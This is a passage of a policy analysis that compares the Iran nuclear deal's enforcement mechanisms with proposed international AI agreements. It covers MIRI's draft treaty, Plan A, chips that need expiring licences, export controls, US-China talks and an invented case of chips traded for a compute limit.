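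None of the four uses snapback or any other reverse veto, although some of the literature mentions the Iran deal. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran, and their lifting under the deal, as a precedent for pressuring a country, along with the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025. Astral Codex Ten treats the deal as a warning because it "barely made it two years", and concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses Iran's breaches and the 2015 deal in a case study of the IAEA.

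### Two judges who can block each other

The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Countries would also have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to complete a training run at the limit, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so the draft also restricts research.

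An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A country that suspected another of breaking it would notify the suspect and the Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser was not satisfied, it could ask the Council for a ruling and for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal.

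The Council can order an inspection only by consensus. If the United States and China both suspected a hidden data centre in a third country, inspectors could be inside it the next day. If Japan suspected one in the United States, the American member could block the inspection. Any finding of a breach would presumably need consensus too, since the draft requires it for all "proactive" decisions. The procedure is therefore weaker against the United States and China, which lead in AI, than against smaller countries. The Iran deal's Joint Commission had the same weakness when it heard complaints, but not when it decided on access to suspect sites.

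The draft gives the two leading powers other ways to protect themselves. Each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the agreement's technical staff collected. Any member could also take what the draft calls Protective Actions if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a country would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. A country taking Protective Actions would have to announce its targets and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

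MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving governments alternatives. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the right to use force makes the threat clearer and lets the treaty limit misuse of that right. The Council would review each action only after a country had judged its own evidence and acted on it. A country that used snapback also judged its own evidence, but the worst it could do was restore sanctions after 30 days. A mistaken strike on a data centre could kill people and start a war, so Washington and Beijing both seem unlikely to sign this article as it stands.

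If delay would be dangerous, the draft lets the head of the technical staff change the compute limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either power can veto it. Snapback worked in the opposite direction, by making the stricter rules the default.

### What happens after a suspicious sign

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, national AI safety institutes would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. If they found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. These governments "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, but the recommendations include no penalty for a government that fails to act. If the American institute judged a model too dangerous and the president let the company continue, China would have no remedy under the treaty. There is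 also no agreement on which training runs to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.

Another MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), focuses on detecting secret violations and leaves out enforcement, so it does not cover what a government should do with ambiguous evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests escalating responses. The verifying body could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, require a temporary pause of some data centres, or impose a partial penalty. The Iran deal had no comparable steps between talks and restoring all the UN sanctions.

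It may also be unclear whom to penalise. A company could rent chips in another country and train a banned model there without the cloud provider or either government knowing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that host governments and providers should have to report violations on their own territory, since they are likely to notice them before an international inspector does.

AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes starting inspections automatically, because countries have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power behind it. A new organisation would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud traffic, and an unusual pattern would trigger an inspection without any state having to accuse another. Governments would still have to decide on any penalty.

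All of these procedures depend on inspectors being able to find the violators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that this becomes harder if dangerous training comes to need less compute, because more people can then afford it. They call the compute threshold at which a given policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point".

### Penalties without a judge

The simplest penalty is for the other countries to stop complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that would work this way, in which governments use security features in their chips to prove that they are following the rules. The chips do not stop a government from breaking the rules, but one that cheated or withheld proof could expect others to retaliate, probably by ending their own compliance and verification, which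 would leave everybody in more danger. Iran responded in much the same way in 2019, when it began breaching the nuclear deal after the United States had withdrawn.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long the threat of restarting AI development could sustain a pause. In the model, one country leads another by six months. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and restart its own work. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower would catch up faster if it began cheating later. If it began 24 months into the pause, it could catch up in 5.7 months.

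The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates mean little because they depend on assumptions about a future that may not happen. The link between response time and monitoring is more convincing, and it is a problem for Plan A, whose pause is supposed to last from 2035 to 2040.

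Plan A comes closest to an automatic penalty. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move these to data centres that each side could audit. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the compute built since the agreement would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each might build its new data centres in a third country, where the other could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

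This arrangement is meant to let both countries build more compute while they cooperate, without leaving them better equipped for a race if they fall out. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, more compute is good in a coordinated world, provided that governments prepare in advance for the agreement to fail. A single country could impose the penalty without a vote, as a permanent member of the Security Council could with snapback. Unlike snapback, the penalty could fall on either side, so leaving such an agreement would have hurt the United States more than leaving the Iran deal did.

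Critics doubt that the arrangement amounts to an agreement. *AI 2040* objects that Plan A has no decision procedures. It describes a stalemate in which each country can destroy the other's compute as long as it accepts the loss of its own. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if AI systems are doing the research, a few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long. A cheating country might also copy its best model and research results just before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems worldwide should refuse to help anyone look for weaknesses in the verification system.

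### Leaving an agreement

The Iran deal had no clause on withdrawal, and the United States gave no notice before it left. Under the MIRI draft, a country could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, but only after 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such strict conditions. They consider kill switches and data centres abroad as further barriers to withdrawal, but do not include them in the draft.

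Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. A country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to draw level with the members, who would need to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. That notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke assumes that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips, so damage to a country's reputation would be the main deterrent to breaking the agreement. Finke doesn't say what the other members should do about a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

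Neither clause would have stopped the Trump administration from withdrawing in 2018 if it had been willing to ignore the clause. The MIRI clause also requires the most from a country when it has the least reason to cooperate, since a government that has decided to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips. Enforcement would have to rely mostly on the threat of force.

### Benefits that governments could offer and withdraw

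An AI agreement could also give members something to lose. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own large chip clusters or the equipment to make advanced chips, so a country outside it would lose access to the hardware. Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, use of the jointly supervised models and a share of the wealth AI creates, in return for following the rules.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of American allies that would buy a large computing cluster and train a leading model on it. Member countries could use the model online, or a licensed company in each country could receive a copy and sell access. The paper compares such benefits for poorer countries to the bargains in environmental treaties, where rich countries share gains in return for genetic resources or safety rules.

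Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They describe a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify countries that enforced its AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Governments with little interest in the rules could then join because the American and Chinese markets are important to them.

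These benefits differ a good deal in how easily anyone could take them back.

| Benefit | How to withdraw it | What the country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Stop sales, spare parts and support | Chips already delivered, unless they need a renewable licence |
| Cloud computing | Close the account | Any model it has already trained |
| Online use of a model | Block access | The work it has already done with the model |
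| A copy of a model | No reliable way | The whole model |
| Money | Stop payments | What it has already received |

Online access to models and cloud computing are the most flexible incentives because a provider could reduce them slightly after a small breach and restore them within hours. Giving a country a copy of a model is more like teaching it to enrich uranium. It may be a generous incentive to join, but it gives no leverage afterwards because it can't be taken back.

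### Chips that stop working without a new licence

Several technical proposals would make chips work like the American sanctions waivers, which lapsed unless the administration renewed them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that need a digital licence from an authority to perform certain work, such as a very large training run. The licence would have an expiry date, so the authority could punish a violation by not renewing the licence. If a chip needed a licence for any use at all, the authority could in effect switch it off remotely by refusing one.

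*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains how the circuits might work:

1. A small security circuit on the chip generates a unique one-time number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to produce a licence that works only for that number.
4. The circuit accepts the licence and lets the chip run for a limited period.

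Thousands of these circuits would sit among the parts of the chip that do the calculating, so disabling a few would make the results faulty. The design relies on expiring licences because an "off" signal might not reach a chip in a secret, shielded building with no internet connection, but the chip would stop by itself when its licence ran out.

If a country or company broke an agreement, the authority proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) could revoke its licences, let its chips shut down after a fixed amount of computation, or restrict its trade. Proposals differ on who would control the chips. Under Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either the United States or China would eventually be able to stop the chips at any time. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several countries would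 have to approve each licence, so a country that left the agreement would soon lose the use of its chips.

The embedded off-switch is only a proposed design, so governments could not yet rely on it in a treaty. Plan A's supporters think the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready within one or two years and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. But Scher and colleagues expect current remote monitoring to have security flaws, and would keep inspectors on site or switch chips off until it improves. Chips already in use might need to be modified or replaced. It is also unclear whether any lock could withstand a government trying to break it, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that powerful models would give some users a strong incentive to try.

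### The controls the United States already has

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, without any agreement on AI, and has both tightened and loosened these controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit some of the purchases. Washington gave up some bargaining power and asked for money in return rather than limits on Chinese AI.

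The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that sales of Nvidia's H200 chip helped Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term, but did not appear to slow China's effort to replace American chips with its own. If that effort succeeds, access to American chips will be worth much less as a reward.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres. Controls on this remote access give a government more continuous leverage than controls on sales, because the government can cut off access long after the chips have been sold. The Institute for Security and Technology describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments of chips to managing how much advanced compute companies accumulate and how they use it over time.

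rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* suggests relaxing the export rules for chips with built-in safety features. This would reward good conduct with better access, as sanctions relief did in 2016. But the offer goes to chipmakers selling to allied and neutral countries. It excludes China and Russia, which might find ways around the safety features, so it could not serve as one side of a bargain with Beijing.

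### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), match almost word for word except for the name of the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, CBS News, 2026), while the Chinese text says "AI". Negotiators would have to agree on what the subject is before they could set limits on it.

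The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. An agreement to establish guardrails does not by itself set a limit that inspectors could check or either country could break.

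## Which parts of the Iran design would work for AI?

AI negotiators could borrow the Iran deal's enforcement rules one at a time, because most of them work without the others. But each would need something the Iran negotiators already had, such as old sanctions to bring back or an inspectorate with decades of practice.

### Verified steps before benefits

Inspectors certified Iran's cuts within a few months because they were counting machines in known buildings. Inspectors could count AI chips the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments' declarations on joining an agreement to bring most existing chips under monitoring. An operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point, and inspectors can check that it stays off. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the Iran deal probably slowed Iran's weapons programme, because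 Iran complied for years.

Inspectors would have less to remove, however. Iran shipped out uranium that would have taken years to replace, but a country that stops a training run keeps its chips, its researchers and every model it has already built. Its declaration could also be incomplete. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would still be unaccounted for after a closer search.

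A certificate about large training runs would also miss much of the work of developing AI. Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which draws on the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

This feature would be stronger than it was in 2016, when Iran got most of its sanctions relief on one day, if the benefits came in instalments. A chip supplier could deliver every three months, after each inspection, so that the recipient always had future deliveries to lose.

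### A penalty that returns by default

Snapback could restore UN sanctions because the Security Council had already written them. No such sanctions exist for AI, so the parties would have to agree in advance on a penalty, such as a ban on chip sales or the loss of cloud computing. Chips with expiring licences come closest to a penalty that takes effect by default, since they stop working unless someone renews the licence.

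The argument for a default is that penalties can stall without one. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Stronger penalties stalled in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that AI rules should stop powerful governments from shielding themselves in this way.

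A default penalty still fails if nobody dares to start it. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other country restarts its own AI development. The main example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In another scenario, where that chance is about 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating in the first six months of a pause would do better to keep waiting than to restart, so the threat would not be believable. The E3 were in a milder version of this position for years, because using snapback would have meant losing the remaining inspections. Stopping chip deliveries is less frightening, so governments would be more likely to do it.

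The default would also have to cover the inspectors. Russia and China could veto the UN's expert panel on Iran in 2026 because the reversed vote did not cover it. An AI agreement could renew its inspectors' mandate and budget automatically unless the members voted to stop.

### One party's right to start it

NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would hold American companies to the same limits (NIPP, 2026). A government that believes this will not accept a penalty that China can block. But the argument gives American law too much credit, since the law did nothing to keep the United States in the Iran deal. Chinese officials can also point to 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback after leaving the deal. If either side could impose the penalty alone, neither would need the other's vote,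 but either could also end the agreement on a pretext.

Evidence of a breach would often be weaker for AI than it was for Iran, where inspectors had measured enrichment. An accuser might have little more than an electricity reading. It therefore seems safer to separate the power to demand an inspection from the power to trigger a penalty. Any party could demand an inspection at once, but the penalty would start only if the inspectors reported a breach or the suspect kept them out. This would protect the suspect against a false alarm, but it would also delay the penalty for a real breach.

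### A complaints body with deadlines

Equally powerful rivals have run a body like this before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the commission that the United States and the Soviet Union created under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It met several times a year in private, decided by consensus, and helped to resolve disputes. Its successor under the New START treaty stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would stay within the limits, but neither could inspect the other. A deadline could not have brought Russia back, but it would have settled when the talks had failed, a question the E3 and Iran never agreed on in their own dispute.

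Thirty-five days of talks would be too long if a training run were already under way. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the technical staff could order a run to pause if monitoring showed worrying behaviour. The talks could then take longer without the suspect gaining from the delay. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who detect a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning".

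Fast decisions need expert staff, who would be expensive. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### An expiry date

Snapback was due to expire in 2025, but Iran's main uranium limits ran until 2031. An AI agreement's penalties should last at least as long as its limits.

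Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when the limits could safely be relaxed. The members could then accept its conditions, extend the agreement by two years, or let it end. A fixed end date is unambiguous, and governments sign more readily if they have a way out. But developers who expected the limits to lapse would prepare to race as soon as they did, and companies would know when to lobby.

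Gan's results suggest that five years may be too long for deterrence to last. In the main example, cooperation holds for 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, because cooperating is then worth more to each.

Negotiators could instead have the limit itself continue after each review unless the members voted to end it. That would remove the deadline that forced the E3 to act in 2025. But it would let one member hold all the others to a limit they had come to think pointless, and the others would probably leave.

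### An invented example: chips in return for a compute limit

The countries in this example are invented. Arland has good engineers but no chip factories. It agrees not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, a limit from the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. In return Belmar, which makes chips, promises Arland 200,000 chips in eight quarterly batches, each chip as powerful as an H100. Corvia, another member, rents out computing power from its own data centres. The agreement copies the Iran timetable of 35 days of talks followed by a 30-day period. A ban on chip sales to Arland then returns unless the members vote to keep it lifted.

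After a year, Arland has 100,000 chips in monitored data centres. Belmar notices an undeclared building that draws 10 megawatts day and night, enough for about 10,000 chips. Arland says it is a cryptocurrency mine. That is plausible, since mines and smelters also draw power around the clock, and satellites can reliably identify data centres only above about this size. Suppose Arland is lying and its secret run starts the day Belmar complains.

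| Day | Under the Iran timetable | Secret run, with the chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Belmar complains | Starts |
| 12 | Officials are talking | Reaches the limit |
| 35 | Talks end; the 30 days begin | 3 times the limit |
| 65 | The ban on chip sales returns | 5.6 times the limit |

Developers rarely get full speed out of their chips. At a third of full speed, Arland would still reach the limit on day 35, before the 30 days had begun. If it also refused to let inspectors in and Belmar had to settle that dispute first, the ban could take 89 days.

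By then Arland has the finished model, which it can copy onto a few drives. The ban stops delivery of the other 100,000 chips, but Arland keeps those it already has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found that developers use a chip design to train leading models for a median of 2.7 years, so Arland's chips would stay useful long after deliveries stopped.

Suppose instead that Arland has kept to the limit and a new government in Belmar cancels the last four batches. Under the Iran rules, Arland can complain for 35 days and then stop observing the limit. It gains nothing by continuing to the final vote, because the only penalty available is a chip ban on Arland itself.

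Iran was in the same position in 2018, but Arland has more leverage. Iran had given up most of its uranium and needed many months to rebuild its stockpile, while Arland could put all 100,000 chips on one run and pass the limit in about 28 hours at full speed. Belmar would have to consider that before leaving the agreement, whereas the United States risked much less at first when it left the Iran deal. But Arland's speed also means that a trade dispute could end the limit within two days.

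In the last event, Arland has cheated and the ban has returned on day 65, but Corvia ignores it. It calls Belmar's complaint invalid, as Russia and China did with the E3's, and rents Arland 20,000 chips. Arland can now complete a run at the limit every six days without buying anything. Belmar could threaten to stop selling chips to Corvia as well, as American secondary sanctions threatened European banks. But the banks needed dollars, and Corvia might find another chip supplier. When American governments tried to pull companies out of China with tariffs and export controls, most companies rerouted their business instead, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*.

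### How far could AI advance in 65 days?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so it grows by about 40 percent in 65 days.

The pace has probably risen since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range of estimates as 1.1 to 2.9 times. Task length would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8 in 65 days if the same speed-up applied to it. This conversion between two measures is rough, and METR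 had not published task lengths for the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

A developer can also release a new model in little more than 65 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and 65 days is almost a third of that lead.

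Other measures move more slowly. Epoch AI's estimate of progress in algorithms implies that the compute needed for a given result falls by less than a fifth in 65 days, so the delay would hardly make the limit out of date. The delay matters more for deterrence. In Gan's main example, if a country needs two months to respond after discovering a secret advance, the agreement can hold for about 11 months instead of 19.

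### Brundage on breakout time

Miles Brundage considered the same problem in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in June 2025 while Iran was under attack. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supports an inspectorate for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear technology because so few companies can make them. But the IAEA had access to Iran and a reputation for accuracy, few people doubted its main findings, and Iran was still bombed. The inspectors' findings did not settle what to do about a country that did not want to follow the rules.

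Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could verify Iran's large-scale enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether it had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether it had. AI inspectors could probably monitor the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

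The Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of about a year. Nobody knows yet what the equivalent would be for AI. Brundage thinks some important changes could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. If breakout takes months, a complaints procedure of a few days would be useful and one of 65 days might be. If it takes minutes, no complaints procedure could help, and only controls built into the hardware or constant automated monitoring would be fast enough. Brundage hopes that AI systems could serve as trusted auditors.

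A 65-day procedure may also be tolerable at first but too slow later. In Gan's model, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field, and half of that gain comes in the last three months. The procedure would take up most of those three months.

### Rivals of similar weight

The countries that negotiated with Iran had far larger economies and could cut off most of its oil income. The United States and China cannot do comparable damage to each other's economies without greatly harming their own, so a penalty on either would depend mostly on how much harm the other was willing to accept.

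Countries of similar strength also have less time to react to cheating. In Gan's model, a country six months behind a paused rival can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the rival. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The Iran deal's timetable would take almost half of those 4.4 months. If the two countries are equally capable, secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so monitoring can deter cheating only if a small lead is not decisive.

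Daley points out that the country in the lead may have little reason to join. Early warning helps the country that is behind, and a government that expects its lead to become permanent would rather keep its progress hidden. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice, with export controls excluded from negotiation. That may be all the two governments can manage at present, but it would rule out trading access to chips for limits on AI.

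Equal rivals do have one advantage, because each can punish the other for leaving. They have also accepted close inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries' own inspectors did the work 95 percent of the time. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked that no banned missiles left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors nearly half the time, and those inspectors relied much more on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring.

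The comparison with missiles is limited because a missile is easy to recognise, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a model can do. They would also have to keep revising their methods, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months.

Inspections also reveal secrets. According to Daley, a monitor who checks whether a run stayed below a limit may learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Better analysis catches more cheating but also reveals more of these secrets, so the inspected government has reason to share less. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Iran accepted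 daily visits because it badly needed sanctions relief, and neither the United States nor China needs anything from the other that badly.

### Repairs and their costs

**Graduated penalties** would address the complaint that snapback was too large to use. Daley suggests closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets. In the example, Belmar could demand an inspection on the first day, hold back the next batch of chips after a week and cancel the rest after a month. Quarterly deliveries make this possible, because there is always something small to withhold. But a patient cheat might accept the early penalties in order to finish its model, and each step would add another decision that the parties could dispute.

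**Remedies for both sides** would address what happened in 2018, when the United States left the deal. Belmar could deposit a sum with a bank when it signed, and Arland would receive the money if Belmar left without cause. This would require a judge to decide what counted as cause, which the Iran deal lacked. A rich government might also treat the deposit as a fee for leaving, and it is hard to imagine a sum large enough to keep the United States or China in an agreement. Releasing Arland from the compute limit would hurt Belmar more, but it would also expose every other country to the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

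**Benefits held by a neutral party** would help most in the example. Another country could host the next 50,000 chips and let Arland use them over the internet. The host could cut Arland off within hours if it cheated, but Arland would keep its access if Belmar withdrew. The chips would have to be in use, since six months in a warehouse would take up almost a fifth of the 2.7 years when they are most valuable.

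The host would gain power over both sides and could see much of Arland's work. It would also need to be strong enough to refuse Belmar. Banks in several countries kept Iran's oil money frozen because they feared American penalties. If the parties were the United States and China, few countries with enough electricity for the chips could safely offend either.

**Rules for departed members** are easy to write. They should end a departing state's right to start a penalty and set out what a departing supplier still owes, such as spare parts and licence renewals for chips it has already sold. Belmar could still refuse to provide these, and then only a deposit or a neutral host would protect Arland.

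Governments may still disagree about whether a state has left. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew again in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the second withdrawal. Finke would drop the right to leave an AI agreement if no country outside it could catch up with the members. Without that right, a government that changed its mind would have to break the agreement openly, and some governments would refuse to sign on those terms.
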